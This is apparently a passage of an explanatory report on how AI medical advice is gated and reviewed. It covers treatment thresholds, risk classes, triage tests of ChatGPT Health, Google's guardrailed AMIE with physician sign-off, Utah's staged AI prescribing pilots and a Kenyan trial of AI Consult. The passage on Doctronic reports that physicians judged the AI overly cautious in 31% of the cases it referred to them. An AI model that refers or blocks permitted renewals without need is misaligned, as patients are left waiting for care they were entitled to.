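The threshold also depends on how bad the patient thinks each outcome is. Suppose the drug causes a serious bleed in 2% of patients, an untreated clot leads to a serious complication in 20%, and the drug prevents half of these complications. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' version of the formula, the threshold is 2% ÷ (50% × 20%), or 20%, if the patient thinks a bleed and a complication are equally bad, and 40% if the patient thinks a bleed is twice as bad. Medical records rarely contain these preferences, so a system that assumes equal weights makes this choice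 for the patient. Nobody can know in advance how much a drug will help or harm one person, so the figures have to come from groups of similar patients. Even a "personal" threshold is therefore an average for a narrower group.

The formula gives the wrong answer if a developer confuses a disease with the event that treatment should prevent. Suppose a patient has had a clot, and the doctor is deciding whether to continue the drug to prevent another. The diagnosis is certain, so the relevant probability is the chance of a second clot. With the same bleeding risk and effectiveness, and equal weights, continuing is worthwhile if that chance exceeds 2% ÷ 50%, or 4%. A developer who compared a 10% chance of recurrence with the 20% threshold would stop a drug that prevents five clots per 100 patients and causes two serious bleeds.

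### When a test is worth doing

If a test is available, the doctor can also wait for its result. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for this case. Below the *testing threshold*, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the *test-treatment threshold*, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

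Suppose a scan for clots has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and its risk and inconvenience amount to a harm of 0.05 units for every patient. The benefit of treatment is still 4 units. Scanning is better than doing nothing if *p* exceeds (0.1*H* + 0.05)/(0.1*H* + 3.6), and better than immediate treatment if *p* is below (0.9*H* − 0.05)/(0.9*H* + 0.4).

| | Robust patient (*H* = 1) | Frail patient (*H* = 4) |
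|---|---|---|
| Testing threshold | 4% | 11% |
| Test-treatment threshold | 65% | 89% |
| Advice at 8% | Scan | Neither scan nor treat |
| Advice at 30% | Scan | Scan |
| Advice at 70% | Treat now | Scan |

With a 30% chance of a clot, both patients should have the scan, so they get opposite advice only when no scan is available. At 8%, the scan is useless for the frail patient, because even a positive result would raise the chance of a clot only to 44%, below the 50% that would justify treatment. A gate that stopped this case because of a missing scan would require a result that can't change the decision.

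Waiting for a test adds to its burden on the patient. If the scan's burden on the robust patient were more than 0.64 units, for example because the nearest scanner was hours away, scanning would never be the best choice, and the doctor should go back to the 20% threshold.

### Warnings that should not wait

High risk to a patient can justify withholding one piece of advice and giving another immediately. Suppose a woman tells an AI system that half her face is drooping and her speech is slurred. Calling an ambulance does little harm if she is well and a great deal of good if she is having a stroke. If the benefit is 99 times the harm, the call is justified when the probability of a stroke exceeds 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, and her symptoms alone put her above that threshold. A clot-dissolving drug can save brain tissue if a clot caused the stroke, but it can kill her if the cause was a bleed. The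 gate should immediately release the advice to call an ambulance and withhold any recommendation of the drug until she has had a scan.

Urgent warnings are therefore an exception to the rule of withholding recommendations when evidence is insufficient. Evidence that is too weak to support a diagnosis may be more than enough to justify telling a patient where to go and how quickly. The same reasoning supports the limited answer for the 58-year-old.

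Warnings still need a threshold. If 10 of 1,000 users have an emergency and the system also sends 5% of the others to hospital, about 50 people make a needless trip and may be in the queue ahead of the 10 who need emergency care.

### Fixed risk classes for products

Regulators usually have to assess the risk of a product before anyone uses it. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) does this with a grid that categorizes software by the seriousness of the condition and the role of the software's output. The categories range from I, with the least potential impact on patients, to IV, with the greatest.

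| Role of the output | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to treat or diagnose | IV | III | II |
| Drives management | III | II | I |
| Informs management | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to prevent death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. Output "drives" management if it guides the next test or treatment, as triage does, and "informs" management if it doesn't trigger any action in the near term. Software that diagnoses a skin lesion as malignant or benign is in category IV, while software that photographs the lesion to supplement a clinician's other information is in category III.

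The grid accounts for the vulnerability of the intended users and patients only as a group. A fragile target population, such as children, counts towards a critical rating. If lay people use software for a serious condition without professional support, the condition counts as critical. A product that covers several conditions belongs in the highest category that applies to any of them.

These rules work less well for a general chatbot. One that tells patients how soon to seek care would probably be in category III whether the question is about a sore throat or crushing chest pain. A narrow product can be in a category that is sometimes too low. IMDRF puts software that anticipates asthma attacks from a symptom diary and breathing measurements in category I, which is reasonable on most days, but during a severe attack the same measurements are evidence of an emergency.

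The category also depends on how the manufacturer describes the product. OpenAI states that its health chatbot, ChatGPT Health, "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but people with emergencies may still consult it. The grid is not a legal classification, and binding rules differ between countries.

The 2025 document adds other features to consider, including how independently the software acts. One example is software that clears normal findings by itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician. The main danger of this gate is that it will mistake an abnormal finding for a normal one, and a risk class assigned to the whole product can't identify the patient affected. A fixed class, like the traffic-light scheme of Abdelqader and colleagues, is still useful because case-by-case assessment, though more precise, depends on the software reading each case correctly.

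### A test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, partly to suggest how urgently a user should see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers gave ChatGPT Health each of these 60 cases under 16 conditions, collecting 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as poor insurance, and whether the patient mentioned a misleading opinion, such as a friend's remark that the symptoms were nothing serious. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of care without asking questions. Three physicians had set the correct levels.

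Half of the cases had a single correct level, with these results:

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Too little care | Too much care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The 64 emergency responses involved only two illnesses, so 51.6% is not an estimate for emergencies in general. Of the 33 responses that recommended too little care, 28 concerned a worsening asthma attack and five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. In a separate test of 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health recognised every emergency.

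In the asthma case, its explanation included the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough. But it gave this less weight because he could still speak in full sentences, and it did not direct him to the emergency department.

According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the chatbot underestimated ketoacidosis in 5 of 16 responses with laboratory results and in none of the 16 without them. In some of the five, it cited normal potassium or kidney results as reassuring. A gate that checked only whether the record was complete would have been more likely to release a wrong answer than a right one.

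Misleading opinions mattered mainly in borderline cases, where two levels of care were acceptable. They raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 32 changes that followed a misleading opinion, 30 stayed within the acceptable range, so the effect was seldom dangerous in this test.

ChatGPT Health also had a safeguard for users with suicidal thoughts, a banner that linked to a crisis line. It appeared in 41 of 224 responses across seven scenarios. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although the results had no bearing on the danger. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the pattern as inverted because the banner appeared less reliably for patients who had a method in mind. According to the supplement, it appeared in 16 of 96 responses for those patients and in 23 of 96 for patients with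 active thoughts but no method. In each group, all the banners appeared in a single scenario, so the evidence that the banner was erratic is stronger than the evidence that it was inverted.

### Replies and later results

According to Medical Economics, OpenAI responded that it had designed the chatbot for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access to it. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of the test format by giving the 60 basic cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and changing the wording of the question and the form of the answer. The table shows how often the models recommended too little care in the four emergency cases.

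| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Too little care |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| A patient's own words | Free text | 50% |
| A patient's own words | One of four letters | 21% |

In the free-text answers to patients' own words, every "miss" was advice that the language models used as scorers rated as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models being tested typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check. The scorers scored only the main recommendation, not the conditions attached to it.

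Such an answer is reasonable limited advice, but it works only if the patient owns a meter and follows the instructions. A physician checked a sample of 23 answers and rated 20 as safe. The physician also disagreed that the patient in the asthma case had to go to the emergency department immediately, so even what the gate should enforce is open to dispute.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew an earlier general claim that natural conversation restores triage performance after finding that, across all 60 cases, free-text answers to patients' own words were slightly less accurate than answers to the original prompt (78.7% against 81.8%). Although they did not test ChatGPT Health itself, their results are a good reason not to treat 52% as the rate at which patients get dangerous advice. But the asthma problem remained. When the case contained only symptoms, the six models sent the patient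 to the emergency department in 4 of 12 responses to the original prompt and in none of the 12 free-text answers to the patient's own words.

Other studies suggest that performance depends heavily on the illness and the model. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covered respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little care in 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. *Large language models for late-life depression* found a complete response to a crisis in 12 of 30 answers from ChatGPT, 8 from Gemini and 4 from Doubao. By contrast, the three models in *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* recognised every urgent case and made errors only on less urgent problems.

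The mix of cases also affects the results. Six models were 89% accurate in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, but half of the 50 cases were emergencies. A program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have been right in half of those cases, but it would nearly always be wrong for users of a public chatbot.

### A company's risk classifier

Some companies use a separate classifier to assess the risk of a patient's message before their AI system answers. *A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance* is Included Health's own account of a GPT-4-based assistant that it piloted with half of its patients from June to August 2025. The classifier, trained on 200 earlier chats, sorted messages into standard, high-risk and emergency so that staff could take over the riskier ones. Every day for seven weeks, clinicians reviewed all the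 assistant's clinical conversations.

The reviewers judged 96% of the responses clinically accurate. The classifier sorted and routed 80% of queries appropriately, and 65% fewer standard-risk queries went straight to staff. The guardrail did not trigger in 1.7% of high-risk cases. Included Health reports that the assistant still gave the patients in these cases accurate guidance and directed them to appropriate care.

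The company's summary doesn't give the number of high-risk cases, so 1.7% could mean one missed case in 60 or 20 in 1,200. It also doesn't break down the 20% of queries that the classifier handled wrongly. If it missed few dangerous cases, many of the other errors may have been needless referrals to staff, which are safer but take clinicians' time. Daily review can improve the classifier for later patients, but it may find a missed emergency many hours too late.

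### When the gate and the adviser miss the same danger

In Included Health's pilot, the assistant gave good advice in the cases its guardrail missed, but this may not be true of other systems. To adjust its conditions to the risk, a gate has to recognise dangerous cases, which is also a large part of the assistant's job. If both use the same model and the same text, they are likely to fail on the same patients.

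Suppose an adviser underestimates 10 of 100 emergencies, and a gate also misses 10 of the 100. If their errors are independent, on average one patient gets past both. But the gate could miss seven of the ten patients the adviser underestimated and still catch 90% of all emergencies. Developers should report how many of the adviser's errors the gate catches, as well as its overall sensitivity.

A treatment or warning threshold can't solve this problem, because someone still has to supply the probability. A threshold of 1% doesn't help if the model estimates the probability of a real danger at 0.5%. If a model has rated an asthma attack "not clearly life-threatening", asking it separately whether the case is an emergency will probably produce the same answer.

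Fixed rules for measured values avoid some of these shared errors. A rule could send every patient with signs of ketoacidosis to hospital, however reassuring their potassium level is. But a rule based only on the customary blood pH cut-off of 7.3 for ketoacidosis would have missed the patient in the ChatGPT Health study, whose pH was just above it at 7.31. Rules for laboratory values also can't help patients at home who have no results.

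The gate and the adviser can both miss a danger that the patient never mentions, even if they use different methods. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a study in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but did much worse when real people supplied the information, partly because they left things out. A system could reduce such omissions by asking everyone with chest pain or breathlessness the same short list of questions about warning signs before the adviser starts. Fixed rules could then check the answers, although most people would have to answer a few questions that turned out to be unnecessary.

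## Clinician approval before advice reaches the patient

A clinician may notice a danger that an AI adviser and its gate both missed, but this only helps if the clinician sees the case before the patient acts on the advice. One solution is to let the AI question the patient but withhold all individual advice until a clinician releases it. Every case then needs clinician confirmation, even when the evidence is strong and the risk is low.

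### A chatbot that may ask but not advise

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this arrangement at Google. They added guardrails to AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), the company's conversational medical AI. A consultation with guardrailed AMIE has four steps:

1. **History taking.** An AI agent asks the patient about symptoms, past illnesses, medication and family history in a text chat. Once it has a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks further questions to tell them apart. It then summarises what it has understood and invites corrections.
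2. **A check on every reply.** A second agent screens each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to this patient, the agent rewrites it, making up to three attempts.
3. **Summary.** A third agent writes a note with the patient's account, any measurements, a proposed diagnosis and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
4. **Review.** A physician reads the note alongside the full transcript and edits the note and the message where necessary. The physician then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

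The second agent is there because an AI trained to be helpful may give a diagnosis when a worried patient asks for one. In one test, a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, and the system replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

What counts as individual advice is not always clear. Three raters who labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations agreed 80% of the time. One borderline reply told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful.

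The physician can review the case hours after the conversation, which is convenient for the physician but could endanger the patient. Read literally, the ban on individual advice would also stop the system from telling the 58-year-old man with chest pain to go to the emergency department. Some of the reviewing physicians complained that they had too few ways to escalate care or contact the patient directly. A system like this needs an exception for urgent warnings, or a much faster reviewer. Vedadi and colleagues mention Mo, a chatbot from the French company Alan, which requires a general practitioner to rate the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes.

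### What the physicians' review changed

The test used 60 invented cases. An actor played each one in three separate consultations, one with guardrailed AMIE, one with an early-career primary care physician, and one with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians, like AMIE, were not allowed to give individual advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had taken the history, and independent physicians rated the results.

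| Measure | Guardrailed AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation free of individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct (scored by a language model) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
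| Reviewer made an appropriate decision | 50.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% |

AMIE's cases had the best results, but the last two rows give reason to doubt the review itself. The reviewing physicians accepted 56 of AMIE's 60 messages, while the independent raters considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only 30 cases. The raters thought the reviewer had not edited the message properly in 26 cases, and they rated the overall quality as poor or worse in 12.

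Physicians often disagree about good care, so some of these verdicts may reflect a difference of opinion. Still, in AMIE's cases, the edits improved the diagnostic quality only 4 times, while they reduced it 13 times and left it unchanged 43 times. The edits helped more often when a human had taken the history. Vedadi and colleagues suggest this could be regression towards the mean, because a strong first draft leaves more room for an edit to make it worse.

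Reviewers did better at correcting facts. AMIE's notes sometimes contained errors about the conversation, roughly as often as the clinicians' notes did. One note omitted pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore described an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician can catch such a mistake by checking the transcript, and the reviewers generally did. Judging whether a plausible diagnosis is wrong is harder, especially for someone who has never spoken to the patient.

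Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took about 40% less time than a physician's full consultation by text. But the consultation times came from an earlier study, and typing to a patient is probably slower than talking. The reviewers also found the work demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

The study probably underestimates what human clinicians can do in ordinary practice, which makes its comparison with them less informative. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians were working under unfamiliar rules without specific training. Physicians normally discuss possible diagnoses and next steps as they talk to a patient, but here they had to suppress that habit while typing.

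### No stopped conversations in 100

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. The patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did not need approval before it gave advice. At the end of the chat, it listed possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the clinician.

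A physician watched every conversation live through screen sharing. The physician had to stop the chat if the patient or someone else was in immediate danger, if the chat caused serious distress, if the physician saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. After each chat, the physician spoke with the patient and corrected any errors.

The supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 completed conversations. They interjected three times, to ask about symptoms of a possible emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was upcoming. The list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointment.

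This is encouraging, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out rare harm. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so by the usual statistical standard the result rules out only rates above roughly 3%. If one in 1,000 needed stopping, 90% of studies this size would include no such case. Ruling out that rate would take about 3,000 conversations without a stop.

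Even the 3% figure makes the system look safer than the evidence supports. Brodeur and colleagues switched to a faster underlying model after 50 conversations because of delays, so for each model alone the result rules out only rates above about 6%. The figure also counts only dangers that a supervisor recognised during the chat.

The study had no comparison group without AMIE, so it can show that patients and staff were able to use the system, but not whether patients came to more or less harm than they otherwise would have. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. No participant had to be sent to emergency care, so AMIE's ability to send real patients there safely remains untested.

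A later appointment also does not guarantee that a clinician will check what the AI told the patient. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit.

### Reducing review in stages

Live supervision takes a physician at least as long as the conversation itself, and approving every case also limits how many patients a system can serve. Developers can start by having clinicians approve every case, then relax the review as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this in pilots that temporarily exempt companies from some of its licensing rules.

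In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments, choosing only from a short list of topical ones. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's output.

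An earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers prescription renewals. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the patient numbers for the pilot's first two stages.

| | Nolla Health | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Start a topical acne treatment | Renew one of about 190 drugs that a clinician has already prescribed |
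| Approval before release | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Review after release | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| Later checks | Weekly sample | Random sample |

Suppose an AI makes a wrong prescription for 1% of patients. The chance that it gets through the 100 cases of Nolla's first stage without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The next table gives this chance for other error rates and numbers of patients.

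| True error rate | 100 patients | 250 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 1% | 37% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 3% | 5% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

These figures assume that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, a system with a 1% error rate has a 61% chance of having no recorded errors over 100 patients. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily, could therefore make a system look ready for less supervision.

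One hundred error-free cases are enough to certify a threshold for a 95% accuracy target under the formula Qiu and colleagues use, but a 99% target requires 268. A hospital or regulator could make the next stage depend on meeting such a target, not just on the number of patients.

The second stage provides more evidence, but the physician now finds mistakes after the patient has received the prescription. With a 1% error rate, about four of the 400 patients in Nolla's second stage would get a wrong prescription. Most errors with an acne cream are probably mild and reversible, which is a good reason to try staged release with acne treatment first.

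In the third stage, the sample size affects how quickly physicians find errors. If the AI treated 200 patients a week and a physician checked 20 of them, a 1% error rate would produce two errors a week, and the sample would include at least one of them in fewer than one week in five. A sudden fault affecting many patients would show up quickly, but a small, steady error rate could continue undetected for weeks.

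### Early results from the renewal pilot

Renewals are easier than new prescriptions in one respect, because a clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug. But Doctronic's list includes psychiatric drugs and birth control, and the AI has to recognise when a drug that was once suitable no longer is. If the first 250 patients are counted across the whole list, each drug will have only about 1.3 patients on average, so physicians could finish the first stage without having seen any renewals of some drugs.

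Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, the first physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. In total, the first or second physician approved 97% of the renewal recommendations.

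The 91% figure is fairer than the 97% because only the disputed cases got a second opinion. A second physician might also have objected to some renewals that the first one approved, but this procedure could only raise the score or leave it unchanged. Before these results, state officials had cited company data showing agreement in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

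Physicians also considered the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases it referred to them for clinical reasons. Doctronic's co-chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. That change could also let through more of the renewals that physicians now question.

All these data came from Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. Utah has started an independent evaluation. The state's slides for the medical licensing board, *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. This is a good sign, but because reviewers sometimes disagree with each other, one reviewer's approval is an imperfect test of whether a renewal is right.

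About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misusing the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

In April 2026, the licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a reasonable defence of the first stage, which the pilot was still in seven months after launch, but it won't apply to the later stages.

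It is also unclear how much review the second stage will involve. Stanford Health Policy describes a retrospective review of the next 1,000 patients, whereas Fierce Healthcare reports a 10% sample. If the error rate were 1%, a review of all 1,000 patients would cover about ten errors. A 10% sample would cover about one, with a 37% chance of containing none.

### What prescribers say they would accept

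LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, surveyed 136 American clinicians authorized to prescribe, three quarters of them physicians. Few supported AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off. Support was highest for renewing low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for patients without complex medical problems and 14% for patients with them. For new prescriptions, even of low-risk drugs, it was 5% or less. From its second stage onwards, Nolla's AI will issue prescriptions of this kind without prior approval.

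In the same survey, 67.4% of respondents said they would not permit AI prescribing without a confidence-threshold gate, but this doesn't mean they would accept it with one.

The clinicians also cared whether the confidence values were calibrated. They rated two gated systems against one that never escalates, on a scale from 1 (much worse for patient safety) to 5 (much better). The system with calibrated confidence scored 3.7 on average and the one with uncalibrated confidence scored 2.1, so the clinicians considered the uncalibrated gate worse for patient safety than no gate.

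Participants wanted different information after an escalation depending on the reason for it. If the evidence supported several treatments about equally, 71% preferred a summary of the competing options. If the AI had data on too few similar patients, only 37% wanted that summary, and 47% preferred the clinical data without any recommendation. A gate could therefore show only a summary of the options in the first case and only the clinical data in the second.

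Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages may not hold for American prescribers in general. In the survey's scenarios of a serious drug reaction, respondents assigned more responsibility on average to the organisations behind the AI than to the clinician and patient, even when the clinician had reviewed the case and agreed with the AI. Some wrote that they would never use such a system if they could be held responsible for its mistakes.

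## Advice shown to the clinician who makes the decision

The roles can also be reversed, with the clinician examining the patient and making the decision while the AI comments on the clinician's notes. The clinician then knows things that the AI doesn't, such as how ill the patient looks, and can stop bad advice before it affects anyone. But clinician confirmation fails if the clinician accepts bad advice, for example by sending the 58-year-old home because the AI called his chest pain muscular. It also fails if the clinician rejects good advice and sends him home when the AI recommended hospital.

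Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, 90 good and 10 bad. A clinician who follows them all makes 10 mistakes, and one who ignores them all wastes 90 good recommendations. If clinicians can't tell the good advice from the bad, and the health workers in Kano hardly could, telling them to be more sceptical or more trusting only swaps one kind of failure for the other.

### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. Its advisory tool, AI Consult, originally worked only when a clinician clicked a button. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the second version, which runs in the background of every visit:

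1. **Trigger.** The clinician finishes a field in the electronic record, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medications, and moves on to another.
2. **Review.** The system sends the record so far to a language model, GPT-4o, with a summary of local guidelines and examples of each level of alert.
3. **Grading.** The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.
4. **Display.** Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red, for safety-critical problems, appears as a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

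A red alert interrupts the clinician but doesn't block the order. If the clinician changes the entry, the model reviews it again, and the alert may turn yellow or green.

The hard part was deciding when to interrupt clinicians, because too many alerts cause *alert fatigue*, in which clinicians start dismissing them unread. Penda made missing vital signs a reason for a red alert but relaxed the threshold for gaps in the patient's history. The alerts about gaps in history were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed how clinicians worked too much. In one early version, acknowledging a red alert triggered another review of half-written notes, which could produce a chain of pop-ups.

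The timing of the advice also mattered. Penda first considered checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often told the patient the plan and found it awkward to retract.

### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested this version at 16 Penda clinics. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They randomised the 103 clinical officers, not the patients, because a clinician who had learned something from the AI would still know it when treating the next patient. AI Consult was available to 52 officers, and the other 51 used the same record system without it.

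Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two family physicians, who also didn't know the patient's group, judged each reported event.

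Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not show that AI Consult prevented treatment failures.

AI Consult improved the notes. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and when the clinician had AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. The trial found no significant difference in how clinicians treated high blood pressure or chose antibiotics for fever. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

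Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events (27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths) to the tool. This is reassuring about common harms but is weak evidence about rare ones. The researchers estimated that detecting a modest difference in hospitalisations and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Why the odds ratio is below 1

The published odds ratio for failure is 0.77, and a ratio below 1 favours AI Consult. However, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult. The odds of failure are the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one, so the raw counts give a ratio of (102/4,591) ÷ (94/4,560), or 1.08. The published ratio also takes into account which clinic the patients attended and which clinician they saw.

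This matters because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group, while the Pipeline clinic saw 2% and 13%. If failures are more common at the clinics that saw a larger share of the AI group than of the control group, the AI group's raw failure rate can be higher even if the tool reduces failures at every clinic. The table shows an example with two invented clinics.

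| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 2 of 200 (1.0%) | 12 of 800 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |

In the trial, the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. That fits this explanation, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the agreement between clinics is weaker evidence than it seems. There were also fewer than two failures per clinician, so the adjusted result depends a good deal on the model.

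The adjusted estimate corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Five fewer would still cut the control group's failure rate by about a quarter, but they had designed the trial to detect a cut of half.

### What clinicians did with the red alerts

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. It rated 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and was neutral about the rest. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

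Ignored alerts can't explain most of that figure. The panel must have disapproved of at least 484 cases in which the clinician followed some or all of the advice, even if it also disapproved of all 232 in which the clinician ignored it. For example, a clinician might measure a child's oxygen level as advised but still prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic.

The alerts were usually right, so false alarms were probably not the main reason for the poor uptake. But the panel had only the records, and some clinicians may have had good reasons for not following the alerts that they didn't write down. In Kano, reviewers and on-site physicians also disagreed about the same care plans.

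Physicians with more training also leave good advice unused. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without. However, the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

### An earlier study with coaching

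Before the trial, Penda tested the tool in a quality-improvement project covering nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had AI Consult rated a sample of 5,666 visits. Korom and colleagues report 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, or roughly 6 and 7 fewer visits with such errors per 100. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

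Although the earlier study was not a formal clinical trial, Penda had also divided the clinicians at each clinic at random, so a lack of randomisation doesn't explain the better results. The two studies also differed in what they measured. The error rates came from ratings of the records, and the later trial also found better records. In follow-up calls during the earlier study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, but the difference was not significant. The two studies' findings are therefore more similar than their headline results.

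In the later trial, clinicians could copy parts of the AI's suggestions into their notes, which could improve the written plan without changing what happened to the patient.

The other difference is coaching. During the first month of the project, clinicians with AI Consult left red alerts unresolved almost as often as the comparison group, for whom the system logged alerts without showing them. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached individual clinicians and told them how they ranked against colleagues. After that, the share of unresolved alerts fell substantially. Clinicians also learned to avoid triggering red alerts, and the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%. The trial added no incentives of this kind.

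Coaching makes clinicians less likely to ignore good advice, but ranking them by how many red alerts they resolve also rewards them for following the few bad alerts.

### Accepting bad advice

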